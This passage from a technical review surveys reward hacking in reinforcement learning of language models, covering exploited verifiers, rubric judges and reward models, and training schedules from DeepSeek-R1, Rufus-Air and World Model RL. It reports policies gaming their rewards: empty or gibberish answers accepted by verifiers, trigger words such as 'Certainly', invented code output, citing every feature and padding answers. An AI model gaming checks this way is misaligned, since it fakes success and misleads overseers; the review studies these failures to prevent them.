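In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained models to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the true score. People compared one- or two-second clips of the models' behavior, and a reward model learned from their choices with a Bradley-Terry loss. The comparisons normally continued throughout training, so the reward model kept learning from current behavior.

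In one variation, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning. The resulting reward model captured only part of the true objective. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. Early play probably contained many lost points and few good attacks, so the reward model had few examples of winning play to learn from.

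Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a reward model with six billion parameters to define the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from the large model. They then trained a policy with PPO against each frozen small model and scored the results with the large one.

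They measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

which is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of how much more likely they have become, on a logarithmic scale. With $d$ as the square root of this quantity, the true reward followed

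$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

measured from the starting policy's reward. Here $\alpha$ reflects how much true reward the policy gains as it moves, and $\beta$ how quickly exploitation eats into that gain. The formula does not hold very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope. Setting its derivative to zero puts the peak at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and the gain is back to zero at $e\,d^*$, about 2.7 times as far. Without a penalty on drift, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to it. By this formula, a run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would end no better than it began, even though the reward model's score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to drift.

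Larger reward models and more comparisons made exploitation less severe. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were hardly better than chance. The Stanford refresh used only 512, though it started from a model already trained on Kaggle pairs and scored a much narrower set of outputs. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the true reward at a given distance.

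Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, connect the useful distance to the amount of data. They consider an idealized task in which the true scores of all possible outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the trainer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of $K$, the average gain cannot exceed

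$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithmic term, moving further cannot raise this limit and risks exploitation. For a single task, $p$ is 1, and 512 comparisons put the threshold at about 6.9. The 300,000 comparisons in the largest experimental dataset would put it at 13.3. Nearly 600 times as much data therefore doesn't even double the useful distance.

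Experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge, and smaller reward models trained on its preferences, closely matched the predicted square-root-of-logarithm shape. But 6.9 is not a safe setting for RM-GRPO. In the idealized task, a comparison gives no information about outputs outside the pair, whereas a real reward model can generalize to similar scripts, but 512 pairs made from near-duplicates contain less information than 512 varied ones. The experiments also used methods other than reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than picking the best of many samples to reach the same improvement.

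### Mathematics: the trained verifier failed

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with GRPO. A rule-based program first compared each answer with the known correct one. In some runs, a small language model then rechecked the answers the program had rejected, to catch false negatives. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, served as the oracle by judging answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. Its judgments did not affect the training.

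The team used two versions of the small model, one off the shelf and one they had fine-tuned to check answers. On a fixed test set, among answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the model recognized from 49 to 62 per cent and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68 to 73 per cent.

The fine-tuned version failed during reinforcement learning. After about 450 iterations, the reward it gave rose sharply above the oracle's, which later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish. Rewards from the off-the-shelf version stayed close to the oracle's. The best checkpoint from the off-the-shelf run averaged 57.3 per cent on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.6 for the fine-tuned version and 55.0 for the rules alone.

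The off-the-shelf model was also vulnerable, accepting 23.6 per cent of nearly empty answers when the researchers submitted them directly. They suggest that the policy was too weak to find this fault, so a stronger policy might have exploited it.

xVerify, a verifier that outputs a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, did better. It accepted almost none of the researchers' trick answers, and in a training run its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's. This is mildly encouraging for the Stanford design, because a Bradley-Terry reward model also outputs a score without intermediate text. But xVerify compares an answer with a known correct one, and no such reference exists for a competition script.

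### Rubrics: most of the new credit was wrong

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and a language model, the training verifier, decided which criteria the answer met. The verifier was GPT-4o-mini in one set of runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in another. A panel of three stronger models judged the same answers, but their judgments were not used in training.

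The researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training verifier accepted at the current checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over all criteria. Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N_t$ is 1 if the credit is new at checkpoint $t$, and $J_t$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the new credit has a total weight of 20 and the whole panel rejects 13 of that, the rate is 65 per cent.

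With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent on medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent on science, with no upward trend. Typical errors included accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion and crediting a claim that the answer only implied. The mix of errors hardly changed during training, though the policy produced more of them.

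The rate can rise without the policy exploiting more, because as genuine improvements run out, errors make up a larger share of the new credit even if their number stays the same. But the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

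### An exact oracle: errors in the policy's favour

The oracles in these experiments were models and could be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A four-billion-parameter model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, and there are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out which features determined the decision. A good explanation cites exactly those features.

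The researchers trained the model for 150 steps with the exact reward and with several faulty versions of it. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Reward during training | Typical error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Do the cited features suffice to settle the decision? | Overrates | 0.667, 0.639 |
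| Did the explanation include the features that matter? | Overrates | 0.692 |
| Is the stated decision right? | Overrates | 0.714 |
| Exact, but one rule is missing | Underrates | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | Underrates slightly | 0.865 |
| Random errors in 5% of features | Underrates | 0.821 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | Underrates | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors in 30% of features | Underrates | 0.641 |

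The verifier that checked whether the cited features were sufficient did not penalize irrelevant ones, so the policy learned to cite nearly everything. On new requests, this verifier gave the first run's policy an average score of 0.940, while the policy's true score was 0.667. The verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly every rollout full marks, and 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal.

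Every verifier in this table that overrated left the policy worse than it started. But heavy random noise did about as much damage, so the raw scores don't show that overrating is worse. The paper claims that overrating does more damage relative to how badly a verifier ranks explanations. If $s$ is the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations and $u$ is the share of steps with a learning signal, the loss compared with exact training was about $1.81\,s\,u$ for verifiers that overrate and $0.77\,s\,u$ for those that underrate. The ratio is 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.7 to 7.3. This is probably because overrating rewards something specific that the policy can produce more of, while underrating mostly withholds reward from good work.

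Training on the sufficiency reward also made the policy worse in a second implementation, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. The researchers could not explain the difference.

A Bradley-Terry reward model can do harm by overrating one kind of script relative to others. It can't overrate scripts in general, because its scores have no fixed zero.

### Why a cheap verifier can be good enough

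Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models with up to eight billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, again with rubrics and GRPO, and compared 12 language models as verifiers. Three frontier models scored the trained policies. When the largest policy was trained with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, its scores averaged one point below those obtained by training with the best verifier in each setting. It achieved 95 per cent of the available improvement, at an estimated grading cost 98.8 per cent below that of a frontier model. A rule that favoured even cheaper verifiers gave an average gap of 2.7 points.

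Part of the disagreement arises because a cheap verifier is not necessarily a weak one. Both rubric studies included GPT-OSS-120B, which allows a rough comparison. Gemma 4 26B, the cheap verifier, agreed with the frontier models 3 to 5 percentage points less often than GPT-OSS-120B did. GPT-4o-mini, the verifier that Mahmoud and colleagues saw exploited, was 9 points behind GPT-OSS-120B on medicine and 16 on science. Gemma 4 26B was therefore probably closer in quality to Mahmoud and colleagues' strong verifier than to GPT-4o-mini.

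But some much weaker verifiers also produced useful policies. Training with Qwen3 Next 80B, which was only 65 per cent accurate on difficult medical questions, raised the largest policy's score from 0.16 to 0.29. This may be because training ended early. Plesner and colleagues stopped after about 100 steps on medical questions and 50 on the others, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-verifier policy was still improving at step 100 and declined only after step 200. The steps seem to have been of similar size. Mahmoud and colleagues made five passes through 12,519 medical prompts in roughly 450 steps, or about 139 prompts per step, compared with 120 for Plesner and colleagues.

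Training length can't be the whole explanation, because easy exploits appear much sooner. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), the source of the alternating experiment described at the start, trained policies on arithmetic using verifiers with planted faults. One verifier accepted answers that were only close to correct. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave.

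| Experiment | Length of training | Clear sign of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues, near misses accepted | 500 steps | By about step 50 |
| *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, irrelevant features ignored | 150 steps | Within the first 50 steps |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini on medicine | About 450 steps | Benchmark score falls after step 200 |
| Huang and colleagues, fine-tuned verifier | More than 450 iterations | After about 450 iterations |
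| Plesner and colleagues | About 50 or 100 steps | No dedicated test |

The effect of a grading error also depends on the task. A medical rubric has a dozen or so criteria, so one mistaken verdict changes the reward only a little, whereas in mathematics one trick answer can earn the full reward. A reward model that gives a whole script a single score is closer to the mathematical case, though its errors may be smaller.

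Plesner and colleagues also report that average answers in the legal and financial runs grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just below the limit of 5,000, and that by the end between 35 and 96 per cent of answers were cut off. This happened with every verifier, so comparing verifiers would not reveal it as exploitation. When Qwen3 8B served as the verifier, the largest policy's score on difficult medical questions fell by half, to 0.08, even though the verifier's accuracy was 77 per cent. The cause is unknown. The results support using a good inexpensive verifier for a short run, but not assuming that a weak one will stay reliable in a longer run.

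### What a return to official scoring repairs

A short reward-model phase limits how far the policy drifts. If the KL divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, halving the phase cuts the divergence to a quarter. But several short phases with the same frozen model can add up to as much drift as one long phase, because the verifier phases won't necessarily move the policy back towards the kind of rollouts the reward model was trained on.

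Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ equal parts, and retraining the reward model for each, raises the final true reward by $\beta\,d\log k$. At the distance where true reward would peak with a single frozen model, using four parts would give about 2.4 times the gain of the single model. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same after each retraining and that the distances add up, neither of which they tested. Retraining also does not remove the loss from selection, because each new reward model still makes errors and training still favours outputs that the model overrates.

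Official scoring removes an exploit only if the exploit lowers the official score and some rollouts in the group don't use it. Suppose a reward-model phase has taught the policy to add an unnecessary processing step that lowers a script's official score from 0.63 to 0.60. If one script in a group of four contains the step, that script has an advantage of −1.73, and training makes it less likely. If all four contain it, they all score 0.60 and the policy doesn't change.

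A long reward-model phase can eliminate those differences. If only one rollout in 100 still lacks the extra step, about 8 per cent of groups of eight contain a clean script to compare with. If only one in 1,000 lacks it, about 0.8 per cent of groups do.

Even in a mixed group, a crash can mask an exploit's lower score. In the earlier example of seven valid scripts and one failure, the failure largely determined the advantages. If one of the seven has the extra step and scores 0.60, its advantage is about +0.37, against +0.38 for each clean script, so the update reinforces the exploit almost as strongly as clean behavior. An exploit that makes scripts crash is easier to remove, provided that some rollouts still work.

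Some exploits do no harm on the leaderboard but waste the training steps spent learning them. For example, if the reward model gives long comments higher scores, official scores will never discourage them.

Egashira and colleagues express the cost of an exploit as its conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, a feature that makes the faulty verifier accept an output, it is

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

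where $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger and $A^*$ is the advantage computed from true scores. If $C(t)$ is negative, outputs with the trigger are worse than average, and training on true scores tends to remove it. If $C(t)$ is zero or positive, true scores give no reason to remove it.

Two planted triggers illustrate the difference. One verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and the policy learned to open with that word and then do mostly correct arithmetic. Another accepted any answer containing "python", and the policy learned to write code and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final success rates of 64.3 per cent for "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent for "python", compared with 85.6 per cent for a verifier without faults.

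In the alternating runs, the trigger usually survived because the policy learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so its steps provided no signal and the policy learned only from the true scores. Alternating does no further damage at that point, but it also doesn't reduce the number of official scores needed for training.

A frozen reward model would probably be worse in the same situation. The faulty verifier gave every output the same reward, but a reward model would still give slightly different scores to scripts that share an exploit, and GRPO would scale up those differences into full-sized updates.

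The usual remedy, updating the reward model, can fail because of the same lack of variety. If every recent rollout contains the exploit, no pair compares a script that has it with one that doesn't, so the new official scores can't be used to train the model to score it lower. Keeping older rollouts in the training data would preserve this comparison.

Restoring a copy of the policy saved before the phase removes an exploit without relying on differences within groups. The trainer still has to detect the exploit, and checking only for a fall in the official score misses exploits that leave that score flat.

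## DeepSeek-R1 and later models: one kind of reward after the other

Developers of several large language models have trained with verifier rewards in some stages and reward-model rewards in others. They used reward models to judge qualities that no verifier measures, such as whether a chat answer is helpful, rather than to save verifier time. The two rewards therefore usually applied to different prompts, with a verifier scoring maths problems and a reward model scoring requests for advice. These training runs can't show whether a reward model can replace a slow verifier on the same task, but they do provide evidence on how a change of reward affects what the policy has already learned, and on how long developers are willing to train against a fixed reward model.

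### Leaving the reward model until last

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The team first trained a preliminary model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps of GRPO using only rule-based rewards (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Programs compared maths answers with known solutions, ran code against test cases and checked the format of responses. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

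The team kept neural reward models out of this training because policies tended to exploit them in large-scale runs and because retraining them would add computation and complexity. RM-GRPO has this overhead because it retrains its reward model before each reward-model phase.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the team built R1 in four further stages:

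1. They fine-tuned the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on thousands of conversational worked examples.
2. They ran reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, including one for keeping to a single language.
3. They collected about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly from the stage 2 policy, and kept only correct answers. They added about 200,000 other examples and fine-tuned the base model afresh on the whole set.
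4. They ran another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Only the last 400 included general prompts scored by reward models.

| After stage | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0 | 1,534 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| 2 | 74.0 | 1,687 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| 3 | 78.1 | 1,746 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 79.8 | 2,029 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Codeforces is a competitive programming site. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to compare answers to open-ended requests.

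Stage 4 used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. To create training data for the helpfulness model, the team had DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, compare each pair of answers four times, with the order chosen at random. They kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and balanced the overall lengths of winning and losing answers so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long answers.

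Even with these precautions, the team found that more steps with the reward models could lead to exploitation. Their evidence is a graph in the supplement that shows the helpfulness reward rising during training while performance on Codeforces falls. This does not quite establish exploitation as defined here. The helpfulness model was trained on non-reasoning questions, and Codeforces tests programming, so the policy may have been writing better chat answers while getting worse at programming. A stronger judge of the same chat answers would have distinguished the two explanations, though either one is a reason to keep the stage short.

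The released model's Codeforces rating rose by 283 points during stage 4, but the paper gives no scores for step 1,300, just before training began using the reward models. The first 1,300 steps, which used only rule-based rewards, could account for all of the programming gain, and the last 400 may even have reversed some of it.

DeepSeek's team also found verification too slow on software engineering tasks, so they did little reinforcement learning on them, and R1 improved only modestly on DeepSeek-V3 in that area. For future versions, they proposed fine-tuning on selected successful attempts or scoring attempts asynchronously during training, but did not propose a learned substitute for the tests.

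An Amazon team later applied the same caution to the order of a whole pipeline. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model with 106 billion parameters and then trained it in seven stages of reinforcement learning. They ordered the stages by how much room the policy had to exploit each reward, regardless of what kind of program computed it. The first two stages covered reasoning and programming, where verifiers are hard to game, and the last covered open-ended answers scored by a reward model. Instruction following came third, although a language model judged part of it, because the policy was already close to doing the task well.

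The last stage resembles a long reward-model phase. The team trained with GRPO on scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an openly available Bradley-Terry model that they did not retrain. They also reduced the scores of overlong answers, but only when the raw score was positive, so which overlong answers were penalized depended on the reward model's arbitrary zero point.

Every five steps, the reward model scored the policy's answers to prompts from Arena-Hard v2, which the policy did not train on. The team released the checkpoint from iteration 29 but did not state a rule for choosing it in their account of this stage. A different judge, Claude Sonnet 4, then compared the policy's answers with those of an older model. The policy's win rate rose from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing.

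The regular monitoring could show whether a higher reward carried over to new prompts, but it was a poor check for exploitation of the reward model because the same model scored both sets of answers. Claude's verdicts are better evidence of real improvement, though they may slightly overstate it if the team used Arena-Hard scores to choose the checkpoint, since the final test used the same benchmark.

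The choice of prompts also mattered. For several public datasets of paired answers, the team measured the gap between the reward model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. The average gap was 6.7 points on HelpSteer3 and 4.2 on HH-RLHF, yet HH-RLHF worked better. With HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team first had to remove examples with missing or broken answers from HH-RLHF, because training on the unfiltered set had damaged coding and instruction following. The score gap on existing answers therefore did not reliably predict how the reward model would perform in training, which supports the short training trial in the earlier checklist.

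### What later training undoes

Using the reward model last shortens the policy's exposure to it, but no verifier training follows to repair any damage. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their order does not protect earlier gains, because every stage updates the same parameters. Their losses were small. AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 85.0 to 83.75 per cent, which is less than half a problem on a 30-problem test, and AIME 2025 accuracy did not change. On Seal-0, a set of difficult web-search questions, the score fell from 54.0 to 51.4 over the reward-model stage, but scores on two other search benchmarks barely changed.

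*HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), from the Korean company NAVER Cloud, reports that training with a reward model after training with verifiers slightly reduced the model's reasoning ability. The team therefore put both kinds of sample in every batch, and reports that this preserved the gains from both kinds of training. The paper gives no scores for the two versions and no mixing ratio, so it is unclear how large the loss was or how much mixing helped.

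The team cites a similar pattern in another model as support. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that scores on AIME 2024 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell after two later training stages. One combined the model's slow reasoning mode with its quick-answer mode, and the other was reinforcement learning on general tasks. Qwen's developers suspected that the broader range of tasks had weakened specialized skills, and accepted the loss in exchange for versatility. The scores don't isolate the effect of a reward model, because most of the AIME decline came in the stage that combined the two modes, and the reinforcement learning used rule-based rewards as well as reward models.

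A penalty on drift may also explain NAVER's loss. The team used no such penalty during verifier training, but added a fairly strong one for reward-model training, which kept the policy close to the fine-tuned model from before verifier training. If the team also used this penalty in the sequential version, it would have pulled the policy back towards a model that reasoned less well. In RM-GRPO, a trainer could avoid this by measuring drift from the policy at the start of each reward-model phase.

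The reward model also received only the final response, not the reasoning before it. Ordinary GRPO applies a response's advantage to every token the policy generated, including the reasoning. Training can therefore change how the policy reasons even though nothing checks whether the reasoning is sound.

Mixing helps only when the verifier's samples produce a learning signal. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, studied forgetting within verifier training. Once the policy solves a problem in every rollout, that problem gives GRPO no signal, but updates from other problems continue to change the policy. In their GRPO runs, forgetting accumulated steadily while overall accuracy levelled off. Suppose the policy starts to fail 2 per cent of the time on a problem it used to solve reliably. With groups of eight rollouts, about 85 per cent of groups will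 contain no failure and so provide no correction. At a failure rate of 10 per cent, about 43 per cent will contain none. In a mixed batch, a skill can therefore weaken before the verifier's samples start to restore it.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reverses the order, starting with reward-model training and then moving through instruction following, maths, programming and software engineering. Reward-model training makes answers less wordy and repetitive, which leaves more room for reasoning within a fixed length limit. If it damages maths or programming performance, later verifier training can repair the damage. However, the verifier stages may also undo the gains from reward-model training. DeepSeek's second stage, which used only rule-based rewards, lowered the Arena-Hard score from 77.0 to 73.2, although the AlpacaEval score rose.

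### Alternating between groups of criteria

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) completed training runs on an alternating schedule. The reward always came from the same language-model judge, Qwen3-32B, and what alternated was the set of criteria that the judge applied. The prompts were medical questions from HealthBench, each with its own rubric. The team sorted the criteria into five groups: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. In each epoch, or pass through the training prompts, the policy's reward came from one group:

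$$r_m = \frac{\sum_{k \in C_m} w_k\,c_k}{\sum_{k \in C_m} w_k}$$

Here $C_m$ is the set of criteria in group $m$, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $c_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise. The standard method scores all the criteria at once, which gives a weighted average $R = \sum_m \beta_m r_m$, where $\beta_m$ is group $m$'s share of the total weight.

Lan and colleagues argue that this averaging weakens the learning signal. Suppose every group's reward has the same variance $\sigma^2$ and no two groups have a correlation above $\rho$, which is less than 1. Then

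$$\mathrm{Var}(R) \le \sigma^2\Big(\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_m \beta_m^2\Big) < \sigma^2$$

With five equally weighted groups and $\rho = 0.5$, the combined reward has at most 60 per cent of the variance of a single group. For example, an accurate but incomplete answer scores near the middle of the combined scale. In a test with 16 answers per prompt, the average variance was 0.10 for the combined reward and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the separate groups.

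The theorem is correct but explains little about these runs. They used the standard version of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so cancels any uniform change in spread. A wider spread could still help if it made real differences larger relative to the judge's errors, but the measurements don't distinguish real differences from errors. The judge may also have been more accurate with fewer criteria to consider at once.

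Chang and colleagues found that the division can hurt training when the judge is noisy. In their web-search stage, a language model gave partial credit and did not always give the same answer the same score. Training without the division did better at every matched evaluation in otherwise identical runs. The pass rate on held-out questions ranged from 55.8 to 64.8 per cent without the division, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 per cent with it. This directly supports the earlier concern that GRPO can turn small scoring errors into full-sized updates.

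Alternation gave higher scores at every model size tested. The team trained on 4,000 HealthBench prompts, evaluated on the other 1,000, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Policy | Score, all criteria at once | Score, alternating | Seconds per step, all at once | Seconds per step, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 | 220 | 90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 | 260 | 120 |
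| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 | 290 | 140 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 | 340 | 180 |

Steps took about half as long because the judge had fewer criteria to read. RM-GRPO is also meant to reduce scoring time, but by replacing a slow check rather than by checking less at each step.

The judge that supplied the training rewards also produced these scores, so exploitation of the judge could have inflated them. Another set of runs suggests how large this problem can be. The team trained the 4-billion-parameter policy with smaller judges and then had Qwen3-32B score the results. After alternating training with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy scored 0.84 from that judge and 0.66 from Qwen3-32B. After training on all criteria at once, it scored 0.85 and 0.63. Alternation narrowed the gap for each of the three smaller judges, but most of the gap remained. Part of it may come from leniency the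 smaller judges already showed before training began.

The order of the groups also affected the results, so Lan and colleagues tested a way to choose the next group. Before each epoch, they trained five copies of the current policy on a fraction of the data, one for each group of criteria. The group that produced the best copy became the reward for the full epoch. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, fixed orders averaged 0.712. Choosing groups this way reached 0.718 when the copies were trained on 10 per cent of the data, 0.738 with 20 per cent and 0.746 with 30 per cent.

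In every search, each group ended up with three of the 15 epochs, so only the order differed. The effect of the order was larger than the gain from alternation itself. The split into 4,000 training and 1,000 test prompts leaves no separate set for comparing the copies, and if the team used the test prompts for this, the search results are too favourable. Training five copies on 20 per cent of the data each also takes as much computation as a full epoch. This doubles the total computation, although running the copies in parallel adds only 20 per cent to the training time. RM-GRPO could use a similar search to choose between a verifier phase and a reward-model phase next, but comparing the copies would use up official scores, which the method is meant to save.

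### Same exposure, different schedules

Suppose a reward model scores a quarter of all rollouts in a hypothetical training run of 1,600 steps. The schedule changes when the reward model is used, but not how many rollouts it scores in total.

| Schedule | Longest stretch without official scores | Effect on skills learned from the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model last | 400 steps | Any loss remains at the end |
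| Reward model first | 400 steps | Later verifier training can repair losses |
| Alternating phases, 100 reward-model steps each | 100 steps | Repairs can begin after each reward-model phase |
| Both in every batch | None | Repairs can happen in the same update |

Mixing the two kinds of reward prevents long gaps between official scores, but it lets the reward model influence training for all 1,600 steps. In DeepSeek's and NAVER's runs, the official scores came from different prompts than the reward model's scores, so they could help preserve maths skills but could not directly correct an exploit in chat answers. DeepSeek combined two of these schedules by adding the reward models only for the last 400 steps and keeping rule-based rewards for reasoning prompts in the mix. This limited both the time spent training on the reward models and the risk of forgetting.

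RM-GRPO differs in that both rewards apply to the same kind of script, so a verifier phase can restore lost skills and also directly discourage exploits that lower the official score. Ending the run with a verifier phase would give the policy a chance to recover from the last reward-model phase.

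## World Model RL: official scores for a tenth of the groups in every step

World Model RL uses some official scores in every training step, whereas the Stanford schedule would have trained the policy for whole phases without them. A language model predicts the scores of most groups of rollouts, and the official verifier scores about one group in ten so that the trainer can measure the prediction errors and partly correct them. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), from the University of Illinois and Amazon, trained two policies this way on 45 Kaggle competitions, including random-acts-of-pizza, the Stanford student's task. Training used about a third as much compute as official scoring alone, and both policies scored slightly higher on average.

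### Predicting a score without running the script

The policies were Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each training step used eight groups of eight rollouts. In a rollout, the policy could write up to four scripts, reading each script's result before writing the next. The official score was the submission's percentile on the competition's leaderboard, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The "world model" that predicts scores is a frozen copy of the language model that the policy started from. It reads the task description, a list of the data files and their columns, and the script. It answers eight separate prompts, each about one aspect such as missing imports, wrong column names, running time or the quality of the solution. A predicted failure caps the score; otherwise, the quality check determines it. Because the world model is no stronger than the policy was at the start, the policy can't have improved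 by copying a better model.

The world model also writes the output that the policy reads before its next attempt. In one example, a script used the literal text "DATA_DIR" as a folder name instead of looking up the folder's real location. The file check predicted a "file not found" error with 95 per cent confidence and wrote an imitation of Python's error message. Unlike an ordinary reward model, the world model can therefore replace the earlier runs in a rollout as well as the final score, if its messages are accurate enough to help.

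The prompts instruct the world model to pass a script unless it can cite the exact line that will fail. This protects working code from false alarms, but it probably makes the predictions too favorable for scripts with faults that are hard to see.

### Correcting the bias

The team describes the predicted score of a rollout $\tau$ as the official score plus two errors:

$$\hat r(\tau) = r(\tau) + b(\tau) + \xi(\tau)$$

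If the world model scored the same rollout many times and the trainer averaged the results, the noise $\xi$ would average out to zero and the bias $b$ would remain. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average, bias affects the policy only where it differs between rollouts in the same group.

To measure the errors, the trainer has both the official verifier and the world model score the rollouts in some groups, called anchor groups. The team says about 10 per cent of groups are anchor groups. Every step includes at least one, so with eight groups per step the share is at least 12.5 per cent.

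The trainer then fits a map from predicted to official scores:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f\ \text{non-decreasing}} \sum_j \big(f(\hat r_j) - r_j\big)^2$$

The sum runs over the pairs of scores from anchor groups. The map can have any shape as long as a higher prediction never gets a lower corrected score. Suppose scripts with predictions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have average official scores of 0.20, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.60, with the same number of scripts at each level. The middle two averages are in the wrong order, so the fit replaces both with their mean, and the corrected scores are 0.20, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.60. The trainer uses the corrected scores to compute advantages in the groups without official scores.

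The paper's main text describes refitting the map at every step, but the appendix gives a slower schedule. The trainer leaves predictions uncorrected until it has 200 pairs, then refits the map after every 64 new pairs. With one anchor group per step and one pair per rollout, the first correction would come after 25 steps and later ones every eight steps.

A map of this kind can flatten differences between predictions but can't reverse their order. Suppose the policy learns to write long comments that raise the predicted score without improving the submission. As such scripts turn up in anchor groups, the map lowers the corrected score for every script with a high prediction, including the good ones. A script with inflated comments still never gets a lower corrected score than one with a lower prediction. The anchor groups can discourage such comments more directly, because the policy trains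 on official scores there.

Methods for correcting noisy right-or-wrong rewards have a similar limit. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates how often a reward source accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, then uses those rates to undo the average distortion. It improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. Cai and colleagues also replace the observed reward with an estimate of the true one, and they use that estimate directly in the policy update without dividing by the group's standard deviation. With only two possible rewards, that division would cancel the correction. Both methods treat errors as random among right answers and among wrong answers, so they can't single out a trick that the policy has learned.

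### Weighting official and predicted groups

After the bias correction, the predicted groups are still noisier than the anchor groups. The best way to average two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, so an estimate with twice the variance gets half the weight. World Model RL gives each predicted group a weight of 1 and each anchor group a weight of

$$\rho = 1 + \frac{\hat\eta^2}{\hat\eta^2_{\text{cal}}}$$

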